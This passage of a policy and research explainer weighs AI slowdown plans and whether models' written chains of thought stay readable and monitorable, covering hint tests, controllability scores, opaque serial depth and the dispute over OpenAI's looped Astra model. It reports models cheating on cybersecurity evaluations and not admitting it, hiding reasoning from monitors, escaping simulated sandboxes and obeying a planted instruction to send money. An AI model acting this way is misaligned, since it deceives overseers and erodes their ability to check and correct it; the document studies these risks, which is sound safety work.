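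The main reason, the project told Krier, is that a secret project could copy any new algorithm. The plan therefore distinguishes algorithmic improvements that spread easily, such as new architectures and better training procedures, from those that don't, such as huge collections of training tasks and methods that work only at enormous scale or only on particular hardware. Regulators would steer companies towards the improvements that are hard to copy.

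This would discourage opaque architectures, but also new readable ones. A separate rule protects readable reasoning by having the participating governments let each other see all AI research, discuss anything that worries them and ban what they agree is unsafe. The plan also relies on open research to discourage new algorithms, but a member of the project has since conceded that most of the discouragement would have to come from regulation.

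Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains another way that growing computing power helps readable reasoning. A company with enough chips can run a massive model that writes out its reasoning instead of a smaller one that thinks in neuralese. If reaching the capability ceiling takes 30,000 chips with a readable design and 10,000 with an opaque one, a company with 50,000 chips can choose either. Its savings from the opaque design might not be worth a dispute with its regulator.

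Plan A would provide plenty of chips. According to the forum review *Plan A by AI 2040*, it lets computing production grow at most fourfold each year, and the American limit in 2032 is equivalent to 5 billion H100 chips. Whether companies would need the advantage of opaque designs depends on how large it is, and there is still little evidence on that.

### The danger of all those chips

The same chips would make it more dangerous if the agreement collapsed. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, calculates from the plan's figures that total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an uncontrolled burst of AI self-improvement about five times as fast. A burst that would have taken a year without the plan would take about two weeks in 2033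 and less than a day in 2040.

Those last figures are probably too extreme. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some work takes time no matter how many chips are available. If an experiment takes a week to produce results, more chips won't shorten it. To fit a year of progress into a day, AI would have to avoid nearly every such delay.

Plan A relies on a threat to prevent a collapse. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's. Chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them permission. Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat. If China caught the United States cheating, it could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. To stop each other from rebuilding, both countries would also have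 to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

Forethought therefore leans towards the opposite slowdown, in which governments stop adding chips and let AI advance slowly through better software. It accepts that this gives up a big safety advantage, since the software would probably include neuralese. But it argues that people will eventually have to learn to make neuralese trustworthy. Otherwise, opaque methods would remain a permanent overhang, available to anyone who broke a ban on them.

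In Plan A, very capable readable AI would eventually develop opaque successors, whereas in Forethought's alternative, weaker readable AI would help people develop them earlier. *AI 2027* also moves from readable models to opaque ones. All three treat readable reasoning as a stage in which people and AIs learn enough to do without it, but they disagree about how capable AI should be when that stage ends.

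The alternative is also easier to reverse. A government that starts with software can add chips later if it finds that it can't trust opaque models, whereas one that starts with chips would have to destroy enormously valuable data centres to change course. This is a good argument if people would recognise in time that the opaque models were untrustworthy. But if the models can hide their faults, the world may have come to depend on them before anyone sees a reason to switch.

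### What happens when chips are scarce

A staff member at Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, worked on Plan A's scenario for months but would also restrict chips and let algorithms advance. The staff member thinks heavy limits on chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Someone replying in the same discussion ranked the idea among about five plans that could compete with the published one.

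The participant who wanted to destroy the chip factories gives a practical reason for focusing on chips. The participant imagines an Indian company publishing a paper on training data that is supposed to make its AI more pleasant to use. Academics notice that the model has also become slightly smarter, but the paper is too vague to explain why. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about biased models and a data centre that is harming fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. The participant doubts that governments could even halve the speed of progress through this kind of regulation, and trusts them much more to control physical objects such as chips.

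But scarce chips make designs that need fewer of them more attractive. In the earlier example, a company with 15,000 chips can reach the ceiling with the opaque design, which needs 10,000, but not with the readable one, which needs 30,000. Every company in this position would have a reason to look for designs that do more with each chip, and latent reasoning is an obvious candidate.

This effect would be weaker if latent reasoning turned out not to save much computing power in practice. Scarce chips would also make latent reasoning harder to test, which would slow companies' search for an opaque design even though the scarcity makes them want one. This shortage of experiments might matter more over a few years, but over 15 to 30 years the constant reward for efficiency seems more likely to outweigh it, unless regulators also restrict opaque designs.

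### Extra years and new kinds of AI

A long slowdown also gives researchers time to move beyond language models. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2025 that he was not sure existing efforts to delay AI were helping. He believes the path to human-level AI depends on researchers who test ideas on toy models and publish what they find. They don't need giant data centres, so a limit on large training runs would not stop them. Once they have developed the right method, he expects tens of thousands of groups around the world could use it to train a superintelligence.

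Today's models stay readable because they learn from human writing and have to pass their long reasoning through text, but neither might be true of a different kind of AI. If Byrnes is right, extending the slowdown by ten years adds ten years in which somebody might make readable language models obsolete.

One reply to this worry was that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing. If so, a small group could make few improvements. But that figure describes improvements to AI much like today's, and Byrnes expects a different kind, so past progress is a weak guide. Another reader, in the discussion of the Forethought essay, doubts that present language models can learn new skills fast enough to cause a rapid takeoff by themselves. However, these models are funding a huge build-up of chips that would be available to whoever discovered something better. On that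 view, Plan A would protect readable language models but make their eventual replacement more dangerous.

A commenter who cited Byrnes wanted to ban researchers from sharing new AI methods, much as the United States has restricted knowledge of military radar since the Second World War. A member of the AI Futures Project answered that such limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but was open to them if they had enough political support. Secrecy also might not last, and if American and Chinese officials both learned of a very efficient method, each government could run it in a facility hidden from the other.

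### Which kinds of slowdown favour readable designs

The effect on design depends on what a slowdown leaves developers free to improve.

| Kind of slowdown | How developers can still make progress | Likely effect on design |
|---|---|---|
| Governments allow more chips but restrict new algorithms, as in Plan A | Larger models and longer written reasoning | Favours readable reasoning |
| Governments limit chips but not algorithms, as the Lightcone staff member suggests | Getting more from each chip | Favours efficient designs, which may be opaque |
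| Governments restrict both, as in MIRI's draft | Approved methods on a small scale | Keeps whatever designs officials approve |
| Companies wait between models, as Amodei proposes | Nearly everything, with delays | Little effect |
| One company slows down alone | Whatever its lead leaves time for | Favours readable reasoning until a rival catches up |

Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would not change the costs of readable and opaque designs. It might slightly favour opaque ones. A company that can use only a few much stronger models a year to build their successors has a reason to make each step as large as possible, using any design that helps, whether or not people can read it. But the company would also have more time to study each model before relying on it, which could lead it to reject a design its staff can't read. Both effects are probably small.

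MIRI's draft would protect readable reasoning only if the officials who approve new methods cared about it, and MIRI wants a whitelist for a different reason. The draft's limits on research would still address Byrnes's objection better than Plan A does, because they would apply to small experiments as well as large ones. The drawback is that they would require much closer supervision of researchers.

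Readable reasoning becomes clearly more attractive than it is today only when chips are plentiful and algorithms are restricted. Much of that effect comes from restricting algorithms, and Plan A's governments would still have to ban opaque designs that they considered unsafe. A government that wants AI to reason in readable text would therefore need a policy on design at any pace of development, and would need it more if it slowed AI by making chips scarce.

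## Whether readable reasoning shows what a model is doing, and whether it will last

A rule about architecture can keep a model's long reasoning in text, but it can't make the text accurate or complete. It also can't stop an ordinary transformer from getting better at solving problems without writing anything down. A government that banned every opaque design might still learn little from reading the models' reasoning a few years later.

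### Need and habit

In their July 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons to expect a chain of thought to be useful. Some tasks have more dependent steps than a model can fit into one pass, so it has to write out its reasoning. On other tasks, it tends to write out its reasoning even though it could manage without doing so.

A model that handles a company's payments would probably have to plan in text to embezzle money for months while keeping the accounts balanced. It would need no plan to send $500 to a stranger because a web page contained a planted instruction, but models have written down their reasons even for actions like this. One example in the paper reads "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

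Researchers have used models' written reasoning to catch them manipulating data, and to notice when a model had recognised that it was being tested. It also helps after an accident. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, much of what people know about the attack on Hugging Face comes from the reasoning that OpenAI's agents left behind. But Korbak and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this kind of success depended on models needing to write out their reasoning, and how much on their habit of doing so. A change in training could remove the habit, and the need lasts only until a model can do more in one pass or has another way to carry its results forward.

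The paper lists four threats, and only one of them involves architecture.

| Threat | How it could make the text less useful | Would restricting architecture prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Far more training that rewards only correct results | Nothing rewards the model for staying readable, so it may drift away from ordinary English | No |
| Training on the reasoning itself | The model may learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader, whatever led to its answer | No |
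| Indirect pressure | Much of the same network produces the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good can change the reasoning too | No |
| New architectures | The model may reason in internal states and write nothing | Yes |

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that companies release with new models), and consider them when training and releasing models. For example, a company whose model became harder to monitor during training might go back to an earlier version. They also asked companies that adopt an unmonitorable design to document the decision, but they didn't call for a ban on any design. They accepted that a large improvement in behaviour might justify a small loss of monitorability. An unconditional promise to preserve today's chains of thought could rule out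 useful kinds of training.

### What the hint test measures

The best-known test of whether models write down what influenced them, from Anthropic in 2025, compares a model's answers to two versions of a question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a variant in which a model first answers a multiple-choice question, say with B. The researchers then ask again, adding a line that says a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the added line presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

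In Anthropic's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint it had used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. In most cases, then, a reader would have seen an argument for the hinted answer but no mention of the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a follow-up with 12 downloadable models and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged hints at different rates in their reasoning and in their final answers, so someone who reads only the answer may get a different impression from someone who also reads the reasoning.

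These percentages mostly measure whether models habitually write down what influenced their answers. Following a hint takes almost no reasoning, so a model can do it in a single forward pass and doesn't need to write about it. Korbak and colleagues complained that tests of this kind typically use simple questions and can't separate habit from need. A low score is good evidence that a monitor will miss small influences, but much weaker evidence that a model could keep a long plan out of its text.

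Researchers can test whether a model depends on its text by changing a line and seeing what happens. In the warehouse sum, they might replace 408 with 418. A model that continues from the altered line will fill 51 boxes instead of 50, which shows that its answer depended on the text. A model that still answers 50 has either worked out the sum elsewhere or noticed the mistake. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses such injected errors and concludes that how much the written reasoning affects the result depends on the difficulty of the task. A 2025 study by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, which the position paper cites, found that models struggle to evade monitors when they need a chain of thought for the task. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise describes that year's models as typically monitorable on such tasks, with no guarantee that this would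 continue.

Some researchers also object that a model can leave out a hint without giving a false account of its reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, which tested small and medium-sized models, makes this argument. Conversely, a model can mention a hint that did not influence it. The objection about omissions is fair, but an overseer may be no better off with an omission than with a lie. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work in which models appeared faithful but were still hard to monitor because they omitted key factors. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, therefore proposes measuring monitorability directly.

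However, a hard task can include easy decisions that need little written reasoning. A model may need pages of reasoning to break into a computer but almost none to decide to break a rule along the way. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported the results of 475 cybersecurity test runs on each of five leading models. All five cheated, for instance by looking up answers online. The models often didn't reason about the cheating in their chains of thought, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), and some wrote hardly anything for the step that the testers had flagged. Asking the models afterwards also worked poorly, since they described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

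The most serious weakness of the argument from need is probably that it covers only schemes that are themselves complicated. A model may do one harmful thing in the middle of a complicated, legitimate task and leave no trace of it in the text.

### Whether models can control what they write

Even a model that has to write out its reasoning could try to leave out the incriminating parts. OpenAI studied this ability, which it calls controllability, in March 2026. It tests a model by asking it to change its chain of thought in some way and checking whether it complies. Low scores are reassuring, because a model that can't alter its reasoning when asked probably can't alter it to hide a plan either.

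The scores have risen quickly. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports results from the GPT-6 Astra system card, based on more than 13,000 tasks. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In some cases Astra also wrote much less reasoning after testers told it that someone was monitoring it.

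That removes much of the reassurance, but it doesn't prove that models hide things in ordinary use. In the same system card, OpenAI reported about half as many serious signs of misbehaviour from Astra as from GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A model can behave better than its predecessor and still be harder to check, so overseers have to rely more on the good behaviour being genuine. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, OpenAI's later research also found that in some tests, models with more control over their text were no better at getting past monitors.

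A scheme that takes tens of thousands of words to plan may still show up in a model's written reasoning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but have trouble keeping it out when the reasoning runs to that length. AISI tested only models explicitly instructed to do this, and gave no figures for how often models do it unasked.

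OpenAI found that its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Mowshowitz quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and adds that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they had access to both the reasoning and the actions. He expects that monitoring the reasoning alone will soon have little value in the cases that matter most.

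### Why models need to write less

In November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI measured monitorability indirectly, through how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control the chain of thought it writes. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and training on text generated by other models could increase control. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

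Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Developers measure success by perplexity, and lower is better. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one half every time, its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists figures OpenAI released for its main test set, which comes from its own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5 to 2.1.

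Models that predict text better also tend to be better at silent reasoning, because people often write down a result without the steps that led to it. If a document describes the 17 crates, the 58 broken bottles and the boxes of 7, and then says that the warehouse filled 50 boxes, a model can predict "50" reliably only by doing the whole sum in one pass. Training a model to predict such text better therefore rewards it for fitting more steps into its layers. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that prediction and silent reasoning are strongly correlated, and asks all the leading companies to publish how the two are related in their own models.

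A ban on looped or latent-reasoning models would not address this cause, because companies would still lower the perplexity of ordinary transformers, which is one of the main ways they make them more capable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has proposed a shared limit on perplexity until researchers find a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. This would address the cause, unlike a rule about design, but it would also restrict capability directly.

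It is harder to say how much of the decline comes from architecture. OpenAI's summary lists both architecture and pretraining as causes of better reasoning without text, but doesn't estimate how much each contributes. draganover also treats architecture as adding to the effect of perplexity. AISI researchers tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Astra reportedly differs from those models in its looped design, but it is also newer and more capable, so the results can't show how much of the improvement comes from the design.

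A clean test would be to train two models, one looped and one not, on the same data to the same perplexity, then compare the hardest problems each could solve without writing out its reasoning. A ban on looping would preserve very little readable reasoning if the ordinary model could solve 30-minute problems and the looped one 40-minute problems, but a great deal if the ordinary model stayed near 6 minutes. Developers are much better placed than governments to run this test because it requires training two large models.

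We can't directly convert a limit of 40 minutes into the length of plan that a model could hide. Students spend much of that time on arithmetic and remembering theorems, which a model does almost instantly, and planning a theft differs from solving an equation. But the set of tasks for which a model must write out its reasoning is shrinking, and the argument from need covers only those tasks.

The findings also give some reason to doubt that Plan A's abundant chips would favour readable AI, because larger training runs usually lower perplexity and so improve silent reasoning. Earlier OpenAI research suggests a partial solution. It reports that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one, and that the smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation. Whether abundant chips helped or harmed readability would depend on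 how companies divided them between longer written reasoning and bigger models.

### What AISI found in December

AISI had predicted some of this decline. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) described how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without intervention. The institute then tracked the relevant properties in models that companies gave it to test before release. On December 2, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected.

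AISI also tested a monitor that sees only a model's actions. The researchers asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandboxes, recent models escaped unnoticed more often than earlier ones, but the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The strongest model tested, Claude Mythos 5.2, refused to try in 64% of its runs, although AISI was testing an early version without its usual safeguards.

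If written reasoning became useless, overseers could still watch what a model does, but AISI's test suggests that this is getting harder too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that overseers typically have one advanced model review another's actions together with its reasoning. Without the reasoning, the reviewer would have only the actions, which are already becoming weaker evidence. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

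### Damage from training, and attempts to repair it

Developers can also accidentally make written reasoning less useful for monitoring. A company may reward a model for something slightly different from what it wants, such as code that passes the tests instead of code that works. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies such flawed rewards as a separate cause of lost monitorability and takes first steps toward reducing the damage.

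OpenAI discovered that it had made a different mistake. Its graders had seen some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, which is the direct pressure that Korbak and colleagues had warned about. The company found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. An outside reviewer wrote in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the discovery would otherwise have caused. A little accidental pressure apparently does not destroy monitorability. But OpenAI's policy was to avoid such pressure, so a regulator could not assume that a company was following its stated policy.

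Training might also improve monitorability. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model is equally likely to approve or reject a loan. Its reasoning carries one bit of information about the decision if it always reveals which the model will do, and none if it reads the same either way.

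Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, one of them through training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three, and the method also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models that had not been degraded. Most attempts to train the reasoning text directly risk teaching a model to satisfy whoever reads it, which is why *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* advises against using its own scores as a training target. The new method avoids part of this problem because it doesn't use a monitor in training.

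The method is limited by what it rewards. A chain of thought can show that the model will reject a loan without showing that the applicant's surname was the reason. A model trained to write informatively can also still solve a 40-minute problem without working through it in text if it has some reason to, because the training strengthens the habit of writing but doesn't restore the need for it. If the method works on leading models, it would still take few resources and keep the text useful for detecting small influences and careless misbehaviour, which make up much of what monitors catch.

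### Reading the internal numbers instead

If people could read a model's internal states, they would depend less on what it wrote, and the case for restricting opaque designs would be much weaker. Researchers have worked on this for years in a field called interpretability. According to Understanding AI, the field has produced valuable insights into how models work but few practical techniques for supervising them.

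Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) presents one of the more promising attempts to describe a model's internal numbers in ordinary language. The method uses two other language models. The first takes a list of these numbers and writes a description of it. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Anthropic trains the two together and rewards them when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. To do well, the first model has to write a description that contains the information the second needs.

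In the warehouse sum, an auditor might give the tool the numbers from the middle of a silent calculation and get back a sentence about subtracting breakages from 408. Nobody has to tell the tool in advance what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports a test in which researchers gave a model a hidden fault and had AI agents investigate it. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the faulty model's training data. Anthropic's researchers also edited some of the tool's descriptions and found that the model's output changed, which is evidence that those descriptions captured something the model was using.

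But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, and a description can help with that even if it is false. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the descriptions can contain false claims and can vary with the layer the auditor examines. It recommends that auditors look for repeated themes and confirm them by other means, which is workable in an investigation that takes days but harder for a monitor that has to decide within seconds whether to block an action.

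Latent reasoning would make the problem worse. The hypothetical model in the earlier table thinks for 1,000 steps before it writes anything. If 2% of the translations of those steps contained a false claim, about 20 would be wrong, and the overseer would not know which, so a single alarming sentence would be weak evidence. With an ordinary model, an auditor can compare a translation with the reasoning that the model wrote at the same point. A model with latent reasoning writes no such text, so its translations would need to be far more reliable, even though they would be the hardest to check.

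Training can damage translations in the same way as chains of thought. If a company trained a model until its translated thoughts looked harmless, the translations might become misleading, a worry the blog post also raises. A rule that protected written reasoning from such training would therefore need to cover internal readings too.

Financial Express reports that OpenAI is also investigating monitors that examine models' internal states. For now, such tools are most useful on models that still write out their reasoning, where they can reveal influences that the text omits. A developer who proposed switching to latent reasoning and relying on these tools would need to show that the tools can find hidden faults without a chain of thought for comparison.

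## Measuring hidden reasoning, and the dispute over OpenAI's Astra

A government that wants to restrict opaque designs has to define them, preferably in a way that works before a company spends billions of dollars on training. The government could cap the number of layers, but engineers have no fixed definition of a layer. A company could regroup the same arithmetic from 200 layers into 100 without changing the model. Researchers developed opaque serial depth to get a figure that doesn't depend on how a company describes its design.

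### Counting the steps nobody can read

A model's opaque serial depth is the longest chain of operations that must each wait for the one before, with no readable text in between. To count these operations, Brown-Cohen and colleagues break the model's calculation into steps that each combine at most two numbers. They assume that any number of operations can happen at the same time, as long as none needs the result of another. Adding eight numbers therefore takes three steps, because the first turns eight numbers into four, the second turns four into two, and the third gives the total. Adding 8,192 numbers takes 13 steps.

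Finding the shortest version of a calculation as large as a language model is practically impossible. But any correct version gives an upper limit on the shortest one's length, which is all a regulator enforcing a maximum would need. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have published a program that computes such a limit from a model's code in a few seconds, before the model is trained. On Google's Gemma 3 models, its results were about 28% higher than hand calculations, which can take several hours.

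Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published its own version in September 2026. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17).

Hidden size is the length of the list of numbers the model keeps for each token, and context length is the number of tokens it can take in at once. The half-brackets mean rounding up. In each layer, the model does about four long sums, one after another, over lists roughly as long as the hidden size. Context length appears because attention also adds up information from all the earlier tokens. The 17 covers smaller operations.

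For example, a model might have 120 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 (2¹³) and a context length of 2²⁰ (about a million tokens). Each layer would then have a depth of 4 × 13 + 20 + 17 = 89, and the whole model would have a depth of 120 × 89 = 10,680. The table compares this with 17,000, a depth that no open model that reasons in text exceeds.

| How the 120-layer model reasons | Opaque serial depth | Compared with 17,000 |
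|---|---|---|
| In writing, at any length | 10,680 | 0.6 times |
| In writing, with two loops per token | 21,360 | 1.3 times |
| In 1,000 latent steps | 10,680,000 | 628 times |

Written reasoning adds nothing to the total, because the count restarts at each token. Doubling the model's width (its hidden size) would add only 480 steps, and doubling the context length would add only 120. Sheffield and colleagues, who developed Redwood's version, estimate that at recent rates of growth the depth of ordinary transformers will double every three to four years. A company could double a model's depth immediately by running its layers twice.

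If a government set the limit at 100,000, ordinary models growing at that rate would take almost nine years to reach it from 17,000. The 120-layer model could not take even ten latent steps, so the rule would exclude nearly all latent reasoning. But the same model could run nine loops per token and still comply. Regulators could easily draw a line between written and latent reasoning, but they would find it much harder to decide how many loops are too many.

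### What counts as readable text

These figures depend on treating written tokens as readable, which the researchers had to justify. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether text is readable. Testers can check whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning from the text alone, or they can look at what training rewarded the text for. The first test is more direct, but nobody can run it until the model exists, so Redwood relies on how developers plan to train the model.

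Under Redwood's rules, a token interrupts the hidden chain only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as prose, code or images. A token does not count if the model sends internal numbers along with it, if it is a new token that had no meaning to begin with, or if developers have retrained the model to encode some other kind of data in ordinary tokens.

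One 2026 method fails because it gives a model extra symbols whose meanings the model learns in training. Another fails because it blends several candidate words into a single input, which corresponds to nothing in human writing. A company might also try to disguise latent reasoning as English by running the natural language autoencoder, the tool that turns internal numbers into sentences and back, between every two latent steps. The record would then be full of English sentences, but they would serve only to carry the numbers, so Redwood would count the whole chain as unreadable.

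Redwood also doesn't treat any output as readable if developers trained the model by calculating how to adjust that output to suit the next step. Developers can reward or penalise an ordinary model's choice of token, but they can't make this calculation for it. In Coconut they can, so each step learns to produce whatever numbers are most useful to the next, and nothing keeps those numbers meaningful to people.

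The two groups also count operations differently. For the model Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of 4,490 by hand, while Redwood calculates 1,954, partly because Redwood counts any calculation on two numbers as a single operation. A legal limit would therefore have to specify the method. Redwood suggests that companies with secret designs report their depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both calculated the same way. This would remove most of the difference between the methods.

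### Where the measure goes wrong

By Redwood's count, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much deeper than similar models, although it isn't obviously more opaque. In each of its 61 layers, it twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a small table of 16 numbers. Each run adds about 100 steps, for a total of 12,200. The procedure has no learned parts and could not contain a plan. Redwood considers counting these steps a flaw in its definition, and finds that the longest chain is 25% shorter without them.

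An exception for DeepSeek would be easy to justify. Kimi-K3, another open model, is a harder case because the running summary it carries from token to token does contain learned information. Redwood thinks this makes the model somewhat more worrying than an ordinary transformer, but less worrying than one that reached the same depth with more layers. A regulator would have to make judgments like this for each new design. However, the overcounting is tiny compared with the thousandfold jump from latent reasoning.

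Depth can also miss a dangerous change. Suppose a thousand models each think for an hour in internal numbers and send each other messages in English. If they start exchanging the numbers directly, depth barely increases, because the models work in parallel. But a group that people could partly supervise has become a single hidden system with a thousand times the computation of one model. To detect this, Redwood proposes also measuring the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

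The depth also doesn't change if a model's chain of thought turns into gibberish during training, because Redwood still counts every token as readable. It doesn't change either if a company trains its model to skip written steps and do several in one pass. Redwood accepts this because it wants a figure that companies can know in advance, and it recommends using the figure alongside direct tests of monitorability.

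Counting loops alone would be worse, because it would miss hidden steps that build up from token to token. A looped model can save memory by letting later loops overwrite what earlier ones stored. The first loop on a new token may then read what the sixth loop on the previous token produced, so the chain of hidden steps keeps growing even if each token goes through at most, say, ten loops. A full calculation of depth would include that longer chain.

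### What companies gain from opaque designs

The published benefits of latent reasoning are uneven. In 2024 Coconut's inventors tested it on GPT-2, a small, old language model. On logic puzzles that required a search through many connected statements, Coconut got 97% right, compared with about 78% for written reasoning. A list of internal numbers can keep several routes open at once, which helps in a search, whereas a written word usually commits the model to one. On school mathematics problems Coconut did worse, getting 34% right, compared with 43% for written reasoning.

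Coconut-style models are also slow to train. An ordinary transformer can learn from every word of a document at once because the whole text already exists, but each latent step has to wait for the one before it. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (2025) argues that this drawback matters less as companies use more of their computing power for reinforcement learning. In that stage, models already generate their reasoning one token at a time, so switching to latent steps gives up less parallel processing.

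Looping has more evidence behind it. The research model that can run up to 64 loops has 3.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Raschka reports that its score on a test of everyday common sense hardly improved after about eight loops, but its scores on mathematics and programming kept rising. In another study he describes, looping improved multi-step mathematics but did not increase the number of facts a model could memorise. This would be expected if looping gives a model more time to think but no more room to store facts.

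Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop improved their model too little to justify the extra computation. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes an AI-written survey of the research, in which larger models tended to use fewer loops. The 3.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32 in training, ByteDance's Ouro used four, and a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026 used two. The post's author had not read most of the papers, so the survey is only a rough guide. If this pattern holds for models as large as the leading ones, companies will have little reason to build models that loop many times, but the author knew of no test at that size.

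Estimates of the savings also vary widely. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. The study Raschka cites found a saving of 7 to 18%, which is probably a better guide for a large company. Its comparison is fairer because the looped and ordinary models had about the same total size, memory needs and computation per token.

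The full-bandwidth transformer, which passes internal numbers along with each written token, wrote shorter reasoning on a mathematics test without losing accuracy. But this effect disappeared once the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. They also didn't check whether enlarging an ordinary model would have shortened its reasoning as much. So far, opaque designs offer useful savings and some better results, but no published experiment shows an advantage large enough to make written reasoning obsolete.

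### Whether unusual designs have to be opaque

A model can leave readable intermediate text without writing from left to right. A text diffusion model starts with a passage of blanks or random words and revises the whole passage several times until it makes sense. In some of these models, only words pass from one revision to the next. Redwood counts each of those revisions as a readable break, so such a model is no deeper than a transformer of similar size.

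That may be too generous. A reader would have to follow changes throughout a passage instead of one line of argument, and the early drafts might look like nonsense. Redwood expects the reasoning to be harder to follow than an ordinary chain of thought. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly point out that seeing the intermediate results of a calculation is not the same as having an explanation of it.

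Google's DiffusionGemma passes internal numbers as well as words between revisions, so Redwood counts the whole process as one long hidden chain. However, Google DeepMind researchers argue in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) that they can often work out what those numbers represent. If they are right, a strict limit on depth would forbid a model that specialists can partly read while allowing a word-only model whose drafts nobody can follow.

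Redwood welcomes this research but doubts that it can fully replace a chain of thought, and predicts that it will work less well on larger models. Neither side has tested that prediction on a model as capable as the leading ones. The study is a good reason not to treat every unfamiliar design as unreadable, but a weaker reason to let companies switch to one, because a method that often works may not be reliable enough to catch a model that is trying to hide something.

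### The report about Astra

The argument became public about two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model used looping. According to the forum post on Astra, the article linked OpenAI's approach to the 3.5-billion-parameter research model and mentioned that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

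Critics responded before they knew how large the change was. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the move "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face only weeks earlier.

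According to Kahn, several of the experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If OpenAI made looping respectable, other companies might copy it and go further. Confusion about the technique also caused some of the alarm. Kahn's article says that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer. That isn't true of looped models in general, and OpenAI's system card describes Astra writing a chain of thought.

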